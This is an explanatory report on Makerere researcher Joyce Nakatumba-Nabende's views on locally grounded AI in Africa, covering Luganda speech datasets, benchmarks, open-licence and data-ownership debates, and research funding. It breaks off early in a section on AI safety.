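# Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende's public views on responsible and locally grounded AI in Africa

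## Who is Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende, and where has she stated her views?

Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende is a Ugandan computer scientist at Makerere University in Kampala. She heads the Makerere AI Lab and leads the university's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Data Science, which opened in March 2025. She works on machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from examples, and applies it mainly to farming, health care and language in Uganda. Since February 2026 she has also sat on the United Nations' 40-member scientific panel on AI. Much of what she has said publicly is about responsible AI, which means building and using AI so that it is fair, accountable, lawful and useful to the people it affects.

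According to her Makerere University staff page, *Joyce Nabende Nakatumba*, she is now a senior lecturer in the Department of Computer Science. She took a first degree at Mbarara University of Science and Technology, a master's at Makerere and a doctorate in computer science at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands. A biography from ARUA, an alliance of African research universities, has "Prof." in its heading, *Prof. Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende*, but "senior lecturer" in its first sentence. The United Nations' *Panel Members* list also has "senior lecturer", so that is the safer title. She signs her papers Nakatumba-Nabende, but podcasters, funders and newspapers also write Joyce Nabende, Nabende Nakatumba or Nakatumba Nabende, so a search under one form misses part of the record.

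### The Makerere AI Lab

Makerere University's *Makerere Launches AI and Data Science Centre to Drive Africa’s Technological Development* (2025) dates the lab to 2011. Mutembesa, a research scientist at the lab, gave a slightly earlier start when he and Nakatumba-Nabende appeared on a podcast, Practical AI's *AI in Africa*. He said a group of doctoral students came back from exchanges abroad in about 2009 or 2010 and wanted to use their new techniques on local problems. Both dates would fit if an informal group later became the lab. John Quinn and Ernest Mwebaze led the early work. Nakatumba-Nabende was head of the lab by June 2019, when Wamai (2019) named her in that role in *Dr. Nakatumba-Nabende wins US$100k Gates Foundation Grand Challenges Explorations Grant*.

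The malaria work came first. To diagnose malaria, a technician looks at blood under a microscope and counts the parasites. Mutembesa said that a Ugandan clinician or technician may have 100 to 200 patients, where the accepted standard is about 20. The lab made attachments for clinic microscopes and trained models to find and count the parasites in the images. Mutembesa estimated that this would cut a 30-minute procedure to two to five minutes, but he gave no trial results with the figure. The malaria project has since grown into a separate health lab under Rose Nakasi. In 2021 Nakatumba-Nabende's own group was also working with doctors on tools for reading breast and prostate cancer scans.

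In other projects, the group built its own air quality monitors and placed them with communities. It also used small cameras and models that recognise motorcycles and trucks to predict traffic jams in a city with little money for managing traffic.

Farming has been the largest part of her work. In an article for a research programme at Cambridge, Nakatumba-Nabende (2024) described how the crop work developed. Her team asked farmers to photograph their plants with phones that tag each picture with its location, then mapped the pictures to show diseases spreading over the months. But many farmers in remote areas have no internet and rely on the radio. They ring in to programmes with questions, so the broadcasts contain news of outbreaks.

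In 2019, Wamai reported a US$100,000 grant from the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation for this idea. A computer would monitor village stations and pick out talk of pests and diseases. The researchers would combine the results with farmers' photographs to give warnings in near real time. They needed software that could recognize spoken Luganda, the language of the Baganda people and one of the most widely used in Uganda, but they lacked an adequate set of recordings to build it.

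### What makes a language "low-resource"

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of AI that deals with written and spoken human language. The radio project needed one part of it, automatic speech recognition (ASR), which turns speech into text. Given enough training data, which here means recordings paired with written transcripts, an ASR model learns which sounds go with which words. English has plenty of this data. Luganda had very little, although Nakatumba-Nabende puts its speakers at more than two million. Researchers call a language low-resource when little digital text and speech is available in it, however many people speak it.

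The lab therefore had to create the data before it could build the software. It worked with linguists to collect sentences for people to read aloud. Volunteers recorded them on Common Voice, Mozilla's crowdsourcing platform, and the lab gathered farming vocabulary through its own app, Yogera. Mukiibi, Katumba and colleagues (2022) then released 155 hours of Luganda radio broadcasts in *The Makerere Radio Speech Corpus*. To their knowledge, it was the first public radio dataset in sub-Saharan Africa. Anyone who releases such data also has to set the terms of use. An open licence lets anyone use and share a dataset, sometimes on conditions such as naming the source.

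Luganda is one of Uganda's better-resourced languages. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, built a model called Sunflower for more than 31 Ugandan languages, according to Wetaya's *AI language models*. Engineer Bainomugisha, who chairs Nakatumba-Nabende's department, told Wetaya that the main difficulty in this work is the shortage of good texts and recordings. Sunbird AI's *Bridging the linguistic divide* (2023) records that the Makerere lab had earlier helped to reduce the shortage slightly, with 25,000 sentences translated across five local languages.

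Low-resource languages are easy to confuse with endangered ones. Wetaya cites a 2021 newspaper story that listed 23 of Uganda's languages as close to extinction, including Ruruuli, and Bainomugisha knew of some with about two speakers left. Someone needs to record such languages while there is still time. Luganda is in no danger of dying out, but its speakers lack software that can process it.

### The centre and the networks

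The Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Data Science opened on 13 March 2025 under the theme of responsible AI research. It joins the Makerere AI Lab, in computer science, with the Marconi Machine Learning Lab, in electrical and computer engineering. Its stated aims are to do AI research for African development, train master's and doctoral students, improve data quality and bring AI into public policy. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office fund it through a joint programme, Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D). IDRC's project page, *Makerere University Artificial Intelligence for Development Research Lab*, lists a budget of one million Canadian dollars over 48 months.

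Accounts differ on how many students the centre trains. Odyek, in *Makerere University AI research hub to tackle Uganda's devt needs*, gives 13 master's and doctoral students. According to the university's report, ten graduate students received scholarships at the launch. Thirteen may be the planned total and ten the first awards, but neither account explains the difference. The programme is small either way. For comparison, Nakatumba-Nabende's staff page lists three doctoral and 21 master's students she has supervised, on subjects from cassava disease to gender bias in Luganda–English translation. Jonathan Mukiibi, first author of the radio paper, was one of them.

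Raising money is a large part of her job. At the launch, the head of her college, Tonny Oyana, said colleagues had feared the lab would collapse before she found the resources to keep it going. The centre has since taken on wider tasks. In March 2026 RENU (2026), the network that connects Uganda's universities and research institutes, announced a national research cloud with shared computing power and data storage. The cloud is part of a training academy in which the centre is a partner.

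Outside the university, she sits on the board of Data Science Africa, which runs week-long workshops and summer schools in a different country each time, and a 2022 biography by DS-I Africa, a health data science consortium, lists her as a founding member of the Ugandan chapter. She also co-chairs the consortium's steering committee, according to Academic Medical Education's *Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende*, and belongs to the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Network Africa (RAIN Africa).

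Nakatumba-Nabende is a founding member of the Open for Good Alliance, the affiliation most relevant to her public statements. About 13 organisations formed it in 2020 to share good practice in producing more and better open training data, chiefly for Africa and Asia. One of them was IDRC, which now funds her centre.

### The public record

The evidence for her views comes from one long interview, one signed article, three public events, two short statements for announcements, and a number of technical papers. These sources vary in strength.

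The longest and earliest source is *AI in Africa*, released in 2021, which has a full public transcript. She answers questions at length and unscripted, so it is the best guide to how she reasons. However, it predates ChatGPT, so it cannot show what she thinks of the systems that most people now mean by AI. Mutembesa also answers some of the questions. The hosts asked him about bias and ethics in collecting data, and he set out the lab's three-step method: find a problem that matters locally, match it to a technique, and tie it to a beneficiary. His answers are good evidence of the lab's practice, but even though she ran the lab, her own views have to be drawn from her own answers.

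The January 2024 article carries her name alone. She and a colleague, Andrew Katumba, had visited Cambridge in spring 2023, and the article appeared on the website of the programme they went to meet. That makes it reliable on what the lab built and why. But it is a project story for a partner's readers, so it is unlikely to dwell on disagreements with funders or companies.

Her remarks at three events in 2025 are available only through reports by journalists or press officers. Two writers covered the same speech at the March launch. The university's communications officer quotes her as saying that the lab's innovations are "not just theoretical but are solving real challenges in society". Odyek, who quotes much less of the speech in the newspaper *New Vision*, has "solving real challenges in society, not just theoretical". At least one of them has changed her wording, so it is reasonable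 to rely on these reports for the substance of what she said but unwise to rely on a particular word.

She next spoke at the Kampala Geopolitics Conference. *Reclaiming the Narrative* (Atukunda, 2025) covered her panel on AI, misinformation and democracy in April, and includes three quotations from her, totaling fewer than a hundred words. It leaves out anything else she said, including any reasons she gave.

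Then, on 7 August, she spoke in Nairobi at Wikimania, the annual conference of the Wikipedia movement. The programme entry, Wikimania's *Dr. Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende*, lists a 55-minute keynote panel with three other speakers, including the South African data scientist Vukosi Marivate. Lawi (2025), in *African tech leaders chart Wikipedia’s AI future in Nairobi*, quotes her directly once and attributes the warnings about AI to her and Marivate jointly, so readers can't tell from the article which of them said what. The programme links to a video of the session, where this can be checked.

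Two short statements date from early 2026. One accompanied the release of WAXAL, a speech dataset for 21 African languages that Google funded and Makerere helped to collect. TechCabal's *Google joins push to localise AI for African languages with speech database* printed two sentences from her, while Google's own post, *Introducing WAXAL*, does not quote her. The other statement, a single sentence, marked her UN appointment. AI4D (2026) published it on 12 February, and IDRC's *AI for Development research partners appointed to the UN’s new expert panel* repeats it. Both publications come from the programme that funds her centre. A quotation in an announcement is normally brief, and the issuer approves it before release. It can show what she was willing to put her name to, but the absence of doubts about a project or sponsor is not evidence that she had none.

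The technical papers are far more detailed, but their arguments belong to teams. She is third of five authors on the radio paper and first of eleven on a 2024 article about building text and speech datasets for East African languages. The first author usually did or led most of the work, so the 2024 article is stronger evidence of her thinking, though its recommendations are still the group's. She is also one of the editors of the proceedings of a 2025 conference on AI for African languages, which include *Promoting Uganda's Major Local Languages* (Kisejjere, Magala and Sserwadda, 2026), a paper presenting new Luganda models. Her editing is even weaker evidence of her views, because an editor vouches that a paper deserves publication but need not agree with it.

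## Why does she want AI built on African languages and with local users?

Nakatumba-Nabende's case begins with training data. According to Makerere University, she recalled at the launch of the Makerere centre in March 2025 that when the lab started, there were no datasets for African languages, health or many other fields.

Without examples in African languages, AI systems built elsewhere will serve speakers of those languages badly. Nakatumba-Nabende mostly leaves this point implicit when she speaks, but she, Babirye and colleagues state it outright in *Building Text and Speech Benchmark Datasets and Models* (2024). They write that speech recognition does very well in English, French, Chinese and Japanese because good recordings are abundant, and that African languages have missed out mainly for lack of them. When Google and its African partners released the WAXAL speech dataset in February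 2026, she said in a statement carried by IT-Online that AI, to have a real impact in Africa, "must speak our languages and understand our contexts".

She wants AI to suit local conditions as well as local languages. Software might transcribe Luganda perfectly and still advise a farmer to irrigate, although most Ugandan farmland depends on rain. Someone who knows the farms would have to catch that mistake, because more recordings would not prevent it. Her argument is therefore about who helps build AI as well as about data.

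She has said little about bias herself. At the end of her 2021 interview on Practical AI, she named data collection as a big problem and said she hoped to hear how other African groups make sure their data is unbiased, representative and inclusive, but she did not offer a method there. Mutembesa spoke about bias at greater length in the same interview. He described choosing places and participants with the national crop service and trying to balance women and men, which local customs sometimes made difficult.

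### Building with the people who will use it

The cancer project is her clearest example of how she thinks the work should be done. Doctors who had heard about the lab asked it for help. The two groups wrote funding proposals together, and the doctors hosted the computer scientists at the centre where they recruit and test patients. The doctors also marked the images, because a computer scientist may not know where the lesion is on an MRI scan. She said that by the time a tool was ready to test, its users had helped make it.

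Farming projects could instead start with a grant and an idea from the lab. She would take the idea to agricultural experts, and work began only after they understood and approved it. The experts could therefore veto a project, which is less influence than helping to choose the problem. By her account, farmers became involved later, at workshops where they learned to use a tool and said what they liked or disliked about it. Agricultural experts also attended, because farmers often had questions about crops that programmers couldn't answer.

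The lab also ran a call centre, which grew out of the project where farmers photographed their gardens. Many of the farmers were new to smartphones. A farmer might send pictures for a week and then stop, and the researchers couldn't tell why. So staff called the farmers to ask about problems and passed the answers to the people improving the models. She credited the calls with keeping farmers using the app and sending pictures. She worried that a tool would not outlast its funding, and in 2025 she still described "is it being used?" as the question that guides the lab.

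The best evidence in the interview that farmers benefited comes from Mutembesa, who described a survey of about 200 farmers after roughly three years with the lab's tools. He reported a positive correlation between using the tools and the farmers' livelihoods, and said that at least half of the farmers had become people their neighbours go to for information. However, he mentioned no comparison group, and farmers who stay with a project for three years may be the ones who would have done well anyway.

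In allAfrica's *Africa Needs Its Own AI Solutions, Not Borrowed Ones, Says Expert* (2026), Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya and sits with her on the UN panel, also advises countries to decide which problems they want to solve before choosing technology, infrastructure and data.

### The farmers' question service

Nakatumba-Nabende (2024) gives the fullest account of one project. The project collected its crop photographs through an app called Adsurv. It then turned into a question service, where a farmer could report cassava mosaic disease nearby and ask an expert what to do and where to get help. The service was so popular that the experts could not keep up.

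The team then used the real questions and expert answers it had collected to build an automatic version. The software identifies the language of a new question, sorts it by topic and compares it with questions that farmers have asked before. A farmer who dislikes the advice can still reach a human expert, which matters because a system that matches new questions to old ones will be little help with a disease nobody has asked about.

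The automatic version worked, she writes, but not all the farmers were familiar with English, and they were more comfortable speaking their local languages. The team had already built Luganda speech recognition to detect mentions of crop disease on the radio, so it added voice to the service. Recognizing general Luganda was not enough because farming has its own vocabulary. If the software gets the name of a disease wrong, it may match the question to the wrong answer, so the team trained the speech model further on examples from smallholders it had worked with.

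This illustrates her argument well because contact with farmers revealed the language problem. It is weaker evidence that the approach works, since she reports no error rates, number of users or effect on harvests. As of January 2024, the team still planned to add more languages and to work with Cambridge researchers on a version for areas with poor internet.

### Datasets for five languages

The 2024 paper on datasets covers Luganda, Runyankore-Rukiga, Lumasaba and Acholi, all spoken in Uganda, and Swahili, which is spoken across East Africa. Nakatumba-Nabende and her colleagues began with English sentences from newspapers, Wikipedia, social media, novels and other sources. Writers used each sentence as a prompt for a new, short, simple one instead of having it translated directly, partly because of copyright and partly because the originals were too formal. For example, a sentence about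 Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo became one about an outbreak in Uganda. Translators then put the new sentences into all five languages, and linguists reviewed the translations.

The team also gathered sentences written in the languages themselves. Some contributors had little access to computers and wrote on paper, so the researchers typed up their work. The speech data came from Common Voice.

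| Language | Speakers | Sentences translated from English | Sentences collected in the language | Checked speech recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luganda | 7 million | 40,000 | 400,000 | 438 hours |
| Runyankore-Rukiga | 3.4 million | 40,000 | 40,211 | none |
| Lumasaba | 1.6 million | 40,000 | 40,184 | none |
| Acholi | 1.5 million | 40,000 | 40,047 | none |
| Swahili | 98 million | 40,000 | 200,000 | 393 hours |

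Luganda is far better covered than the other Ugandan languages, so the project partly reproduces, on a smaller scale, the imbalance it was meant to correct. Checking also lagged behind recording. Volunteers recorded 1,100 hours of Swahili, but other volunteers had listened to and approved only about a third of it.

The most useful passage on bias is about the Luganda voices. The first volunteers came from student groups and an association of Luganda teachers. The researchers found that these voices lacked variety in age, dialect and accent, so they recruited people over 40 across the counties of the Buganda Kingdom, with county chiefs leading the mobilisation. The numbers of men and women were almost equal in the end, but the ages were still uneven. About 61% of the Luganda material is from people in their twenties and thirties, about 14% is from people of 40 or over, and most of the rest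 is from people of unknown age.

To show how the data could be used, the team trained initial models, all for Luganda. The English–Luganda translation models scored 26.0 into Luganda and 24.6 into English on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation. Scores in that range usually mean that a translation conveys the gist but has many mistakes. A model that sorted sentences into topics scored 0.98 out of 1, but that score may be too high. The researchers copied sentences from the rarer topics to balance the data, and if they did so before setting the test sentences aside, some of the test sentences may also have been in the training data.

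The usual measure of speech recognition is word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number spoken. The better of the two Luganda models had a word error rate of 12%, but it was tested on volunteers reading prepared sentences, which are much easier to recognise than a phone-in programme or a farmer talking in a field.

The paper ends with nine lessons, and several show how a well-meant project can still end up biased. Volunteers who check recordings may reject a good one because they aren't used to the speaker's accent. Readers skip sentences they find hard, so those sentences get few recordings. Payment attracts contributors but also tempts some to copy existing texts. Offering public recognition as well as money brought in more genuine contributors. The team advises checking the mix of ages and genders throughout the project,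 while there is still time to recruit differently. It lists gender bias and dialects as work still to do.

### How large is the gap now?

The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) contains the comparison with English that bears most directly on her claim. It includes results for several language models on AfroBench-Lite, a set of seven tasks in 14 African languages. Every model did better in English than it did on average in the African languages, but results varied widely among those languages. Google's Gemini 2.0, for example, identified the topic of a text about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English, but did worst in Luganda, Wolof and Oromo.

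Speech shows a different pattern. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 openly available speech recognition models on 39 African languages. Luganda was among the languages with the fewest wrong characters. The two most accurate models still had median word error rates of 32% and 34% across the languages, or about one word in three. Only 9 or 10% of characters were wrong, so many of the faulty words were probably near misses. A reader could often guess what the speaker meant, but software searching for the name of a crop disease might miss it.

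Neither set of results covers the strongest models of late 2026. Muchai and her colleagues left out closed commercial systems, and Gemini 2.0 has long since been replaced. But Boechat (2026), in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*, reports that the UN panel still finds that models perform considerably worse in many African languages than in English or French. The panel's text is collective, so it can't be read as Nakatumba-Nabende's own words.

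### Will general models close the gap anyway?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that local datasets are worth the trouble. AI companies keep training larger models on more languages, and a model trained on a thousand languages may need very little new data for the next one. On this view, Makerere's years of collecting sentences will soon look wasted.

Tests by Muchai and colleagues support this. The top 11 models all came from two families, Omnilingual ASR and MMS, each built to cover more than a thousand languages, and the next best model got nearly every word wrong. But training on local data can also make a model less accurate. According to *WAXAL* (2026), the paper on the dataset that Makerere helped to collect, further training on WAXAL raised an MMS model's Luganda word error rate from 38% to 46% on one outside test. A version trained on WAXAL's own Luganda recordings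 had an error rate of only 19% on that dataset, so new recordings help most with speech that resembles them.

However, the general models also depended on local data collection to learn Luganda. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (Nahabwe, Kagumire and colleagues, 2025) lists the training data for several of them. MMS was trained on 407 hours of Luganda from Common Voice, the platform for which Nakatumba-Nabende's team had organised volunteers.

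She is listed last among the eight authors on that study, which also measured how much difference local recordings make. The researchers further trained four general speech models on increasing amounts of Luganda. The small version of OpenAI's Whisper got 99% of words wrong after training on one hour, 30% after 50 hours and 20% after 200 hours. Whisper's original training included little African speech, and a bigger version doesn't solve that. In the *WAXAL* tests, further training cut the large version's Luganda error rate on Common Voice recordings from 116% to 48%. The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.

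Sometimes, though, money is better spent on text than on more recordings. Doubling the recordings from 100 to 200 hours cut the Luganda error rate of another model, XLS-R, only from 43% to 41%. When Nahabwe and colleagues added a simple statistical model of which words tend to follow which, built from about nine million words of written Luganda, the error rate at 200 hours dropped to 17%. This supports the lab's decision to collect text as well as voices. The gains varied by language, and for Bemba, spoken mainly in Zambia, the same method made XLS-R worse with 20 or more hours of recordings.

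Some evidence from text also supports building a model around one language. Kisejjere and colleagues trained ugGPT for Luganda on 200 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). They report that it outperformed multilingual models. How long such a lead lasts will depend on what the large developers train on next.

So the sceptic is probably right that general models make the best starting point, at least for speech. Nakatumba-Nabende's own team takes models trained by large companies and adapts them with Ugandan data. The disagreement is over whether this adaptation will become unnecessary. Much less of it could be needed if models learn to pick up a language from a few minutes of speech, but someone would still have to check that they had learned it. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which summarises the panel's November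 2026 brief, recommends test sets developed with native speakers for this purpose. Even if a model transcribed a farmer's question perfectly, the farmer would still need an answer that suits the farm.

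## Who should own African data and set the research agenda?

Nakatumba-Nabende favours open data, mostly for practical reasons. In her 2021 interview on Practical AI, she said that working on Luganda speech recognition with Mozilla and FAIR Forward, a project of the German development agency GIZ, had led her lab to the Open for Good Alliance. Its founders agreed that a lack of good local training data was holding back AI in Africa and Asia. The alliance also helps people find data that is already available. When newcomers asked her where to find satellite images, for example, the alliance could send them to Radiant Earth, a member that runs a public repository. She has also described her lab's public datasets as benefiting the world as well as Africa.

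She does not appear to have said publicly who should own such data, or what speakers should consent to when they contribute recordings. Her projects show which terms she has accepted in practice, but this is weaker evidence of her views because funders and platforms set some of those terms.

### Consent, payment and licences in her projects

Most of these projects use ready-made licences from the non-profit Creative Commons. Under CC0, the owner gives up all rights. CC BY lets anyone use the material, even for profit, if they credit the source. CC BY-SA adds a "share-alike" rule, so anyone who publishes an adapted version must offer it on the same terms.

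Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues collected voice recordings for the five-language datasets through Common Voice, which publishes its data under CC0, so a company can build a product from the Luganda recordings without paying or crediting anyone. The team compensated Luganda volunteers with weekly internet bundles. Each month it also gave cash to the top three people in each role (recording, checking and recruiting). The paper describes these rewards but not how the volunteers gave consent.

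Common Voice accepts only CC0 text, and some of the text the lab wanted to use did not qualify. This was one reason the lab built Yogera, which offers writers more flexible terms. The team recommends finding a licence that suits both the writer and the publisher, and suggests CC BY because it gives writers credit. It also concedes that open datasets can limit tangible benefits such as recognition, which makes it harder to explain to a community why it should take part. This is the closest her published work comes to a position on ownership, though it mainly concerns writers.

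Someone who reads out another person's sentence usually has no copyright in the words. But Okorie and Marivate (2024) point out in *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright* that a recorded voice can count as personal information. Privacy law may therefore protect speakers where copyright doesn't.

### The WAXAL dataset

WAXAL is the best test of what ownership means because its African partners formally own the speech data they collected between January 2021 and March 2024. Most participants described pictures in their own language, and a smaller group recorded scripts in a studio so that developers could build synthetic voices. TechCabal reports that Google provided funding and technical support. The dataset's download page on Hugging Face, *WaxalNLP*, lists the Gates Foundation as a second funder.

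Makerere collected data in six languages: picture descriptions in Acholi, Luganda, Masaaba, Nyankole and Soga, and studio speech in Acholi, Luganda, Nyankole and Swahili. Google Research credits Makerere with nine languages in a March 2026 blog post, also titled *WAXAL*, apparently because it counted Acholi, Luganda and Nyankole twice.

Published figures for the whole dataset also differ, mainly because it grew during 2026.

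| Source | Languages | Transcribed speech | Studio speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, launch post, February 2026 | 21 | about 1,250 hours | over 20 hours |
| *WAXAL*, first version of the paper, February 2026 | 21 | about 1,250 hours | over 180 hours |
| *WAXAL*, blog post, 6 March 2026 | 27 | about 1,846 hours | over 565 hours |
| *WAXAL*, latest version of the paper, by November 2026 | 27 | about 2,340 hours | about 247 hours |

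Most of the added languages are Ethiopian, including Amharic and Oromo. The launch figure of 20 studio hours is probably an error or an average per language, since the first version of the paper listed 180. Google has not explained why the studio total then fell from 565 hours to 247. The lower figure is safer to use because it is the most recent and comes with a count of 25,536 recordings by 103 speakers.

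The sources also give different licences. The latest paper and the March blog post give CC BY for the whole dataset, but Hugging Face lists Makerere's share under CC BY-SA, with a note to check the terms for each language. That list dates from January 2026, so it may be out of date. If it still holds, a company that publishes an improved version of Makerere's Luganda recordings has to let others use it on the same terms.

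*WAXAL* reports that all participants gave informed consent to a research release under a permissive licence. That wording leaves some doubt about whether speakers expected commercial use, which a permissive licence also allows. The paper's ethics section says that transcribers earned well above the local hourly average, but it does not mention pay for the 5,021 people who described the pictures.

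### What is ownership worth once the data is public?

HapaKenya's *Google WAXAL project adds new AI speech dataset for 21 African languages* (2026) overstates the partners' ownership by presenting it as a form of local sovereignty. Google and the Gates Foundation paid for the collection under an agreement to make the data open, so the partners were not free to keep it closed. The partners also can't withdraw a Creative Commons licence from anyone who keeps to its terms. Makerere cannot turn away a company it distrusts, and nobody needs to pay for data that is free to download.

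Ownership still leaves the university with some powers. It can act against a user who removes the credit, and it can publish new versions without asking Google. It could also sell a second licence on different terms, if its funding agreement and the speakers' consent allow it. A company that wanted to keep its improvements to itself might pay for an exemption from the share-alike rule. Under plain CC BY, the university would have much less to sell, because the company could already do nearly everything it wanted. The disagreement over the licence could therefore affect whether Makerere ever earns money from its ownership.

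Under the terms of its partnership with Google, Makerere University owns the data. The terms give the speakers no share in the data and no say over its use.

African universities have clearly gained from WAXAL. In her statement for the launch, carried by HapaKenya, Nakatumba-Nabende said it had strengthened local research in Uganda and supported projects by students and staff. The *WAXAL* blog post lists work that grew out of the partnership, including a 5,000-hour collection of speech in five Ghanaian languages, a guide to recording people with speech impairments, and the comparison of four speech models on which she is the last author.

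Google and other large companies may gain more from the recordings than African universities, because about 11,760 hours have no transcripts. Developers can still train on this audio, but training a large model on it takes far more computing power than adapting an already trained model, and few African universities have that much.

### The dispute over open licences

The wider argument is older than WAXAL. *Narratives and Counternarratives on Data Sharing in Africa* (Abebe, Aruleba and colleagues, 2021) notes that many people promote data sharing to support research and policy against poverty, although the data often comes from African communities.

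Okorie and Marivate illustrate the objection with Makerere's own East African datasets. People recorded their voices for free, and the CC BY-SA licence lets a company sell those same people products built from the recordings. The objection is stronger for recordings on Common Voice, because CC0 does not even require credit.

Okorie and Marivate also see problems with the obvious fixes. A share-alike rule can put off companies that might have built something useful. A ban on commercial use is hard to enforce because data is difficult to trace once someone has trained a model on it. Without rejecting openness, they want licences and contracts that recognise that researchers, companies and language communities have different interests, and they think private agreements could achieve this sooner than new laws.

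Speakers at the 2025 Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting on internet policy, discussed the same problem (captions in IGF, *New Data Governance Models for African NLP Ecosystmes*, 2025). The moderator, Mark Irura of the Mozilla Foundation, opened with the effects of CC0 on communities, even though Mozilla's own platform uses CC0. Nakatumba-Nabende was not on the panel, and nothing in her public statements shows that she shares the panel's criticisms.

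Melissa Omino, who directs an intellectual property centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, went furthest, arguing that the people who have kept a language alive should count as owners, as distinct from the developers who turn it into datasets. In her view, individual consent is not enough when data affects a whole community. The community should be consulted before anyone signs, be able to veto harmful uses, and benefit if anyone profits. She said the communities she had spoken to often cared less about royalties than about getting something lasting that everyone could use.

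She prefers a new licence called NOODL, which sets copyright terms and lets the community negotiate what it gets in return. *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data* describes a similar arrangement at Lanfrica, a catalogue of African language resources, in which researchers pay nothing and commercial users make agreements that support the speakers. Deshni Govender of FAIR Forward suggested that African countries could write a language equivalent of the Nagoya Protocol, which requires users of plants, animals and other genetic resources to share the benefits fairly.

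Omino added that if all the data is free to everyone, local companies have less reason to invest in it, because much larger competitors can use the same data and beat them in the market. Her argument seems plausible for general products such as dictation, where a big company can spread its costs over many countries. It is less convincing for a service like the lab's question line for cassava farmers, which depends on local experts as much as on recordings.

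The case for openness is also strong. Elikplim Sabblah, a technical adviser on FAIR Forward's work in Ghana, told the forum that proverbs and stories in African cultures belong to the community and have no single owner, so data and models should be open to all. But he also supported licences such as NOODL, and "open to all" can mean open to everyone in a community or to every company in the world.

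Okorie and Marivate give better practical evidence for openness. Masakhane, a network of more than 2,000 African language researchers, relies on sharing because its members have little money. When the owner of JW300, a set of religious translations in more than 300 languages, withdrew it from public use, research on African languages suffered badly. Makerere has also benefited from openness, because Nakatumba-Nabende's team could adapt Meta's MMS model, which was trained partly on Common Voice.

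Another difficulty with community ownership is deciding who speaks for the community. Luganda has an unusually good candidate in the Buganda Kingdom, which has already helped the lab collect text and voice recordings. Swahili has speakers in several countries and no comparable body. A licence like NOODL therefore looks workable for some languages, but for others the negotiations could cost more than the data would earn. Speakers could still get clearer consent forms and fair pay under any licence, without anyone having to decide who represents their language.

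### Training researchers and working with government

Nakatumba-Nabende has addressed the question of who should lead African AI research mainly by talking about training. She told Practical AI that she wanted to "grow the next group of data scientists in Uganda, and in Africa". Data Science Africa was by then running courses twice a year, and its Ugandan chapter was meant to build skills across the country's universities. She also wanted universities, companies and government to work together more closely. The lab chose guests carefully when it presented its results, so that someone might continue the work or take it into another field.

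This leaves open who picks the research questions. When asked how she managed so many kinds of projects, Nakatumba-Nabende said she would see a need for work on language, "and then we get funding, and off we go". She had the ideas before the money, but which of them went ahead depended on funding.

Much of that money comes from abroad. Canada and Britain pay for the centre. GIZ, Mozilla and the Lacuna Fund, which was founded by the Rockefeller Foundation, Google.org and Canada's IDRC, supported the five-language datasets. Google and the Gates Foundation paid for WAXAL.

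Her colleague Mutembesa has been blunter about what this means. Srinivasan (2021), in *Uganda’s Homegrown AI*, an excerpt from a 2019 book, quotes him as saying that in Uganda "we are forced to follow the funding and the rules of the funder". He was talking about the country's technology, schools, hospitals and even the names of its parks, and he gave no example of a funder changing one of the lab's projects. Srinivasan applied the point to the lab, arguing that it may not always be answering the right questions for Uganda, but also credited a Google research initiative with helping the lab and its students to develop.

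The centre's budget shows how dependence on funders might shape its research. The Canadian and British grant provides 250,000 Canadian dollars a year for both research and training. A group with so little secure income has to keep applying for grants, and applicants naturally propose what funders want to support. IDRC describes the project's purpose as responsible AI for development, in fields such as health, farming, climate and language. The lab worked on health, farming and language long before this grant, so Canada and Britain did not originate that agenda. They may have had more influence over the label "responsible AI", which their wider programme also uses.

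Nakatumba-Nabende has also advised one of the funders that supported her work. Lacuna Fund lists her as a member of its Language Technical Advisory Panel, which gives an African researcher some influence over how the fund treats African languages. Her role also calls for care when her own lab applies for funding.

Author lists suggest that foreign-funded research isn't always foreign-led. The five-language paper had eleven authors, all working at Makerere, with Nakatumba-Nabende listed first. The *WAXAL* paper lists the Makerere team in the middle, between twelve Google authors at the start and three at the end. The last author is often the senior researcher. Google has said that African organisations led the data collection entirely, and that may well be true, but its own staff seem to have led the analysis and writing. Some of them may work in Google's African research group, so the divide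 is more between a company and its university partners than between foreigners and Africans.

At the IGF session, Omino argued that Africans could set the terms only if African investors and governments provided the money. She said she knew of no outside funder supporting the models needed for a truly African AI. That claim is too broad in Makerere's case, because the Canadian and British grant pays for developing and deploying AI as well as training people.

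Government funding would have its own problems. Viola Ochola, a Kenyan official, said that public buyers in her country must specify the end product in advance, and that the responsible officers may know nothing about AI. Samuel Rutunda of Digital Umuganda, the Rwandan organisation that collected part of WAXAL, said that officials want proof of what a tool will do, which is hard to provide when a language has hardly any tools yet. If Ugandan ministries work similarly, the links with government that Nakatumba-Nabende wants would have to include teaching officials how to buy research without guaranteed results.

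## How do her views relate to the global debate on AI safety?

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI, including through misuse, malfunction and loss of human control. Nakatumba-Nabende came closest to discussing it at two events in 2025. In Kampala she asked whether Africa was ready for AI, and in Nairobi she and Vukosi Marivate warned about generative AI.

### The risks she has named

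At the Kampala Geopolitics Conference, Nakatumba-Nabende asked whether Africa was technologically and legally ready to build AI models, and whether regulation could cope with such a fast-growing technology. Atukunda also quotes her as saying that young Africans already use AI and social media, and that the older generation had to catch up and "pave the way institutionally". She also worried about infrastructure. "We're afraid of being left behind," she said, adding that Africa already had problems with electricity and the internet and that AI would make things more complicated.

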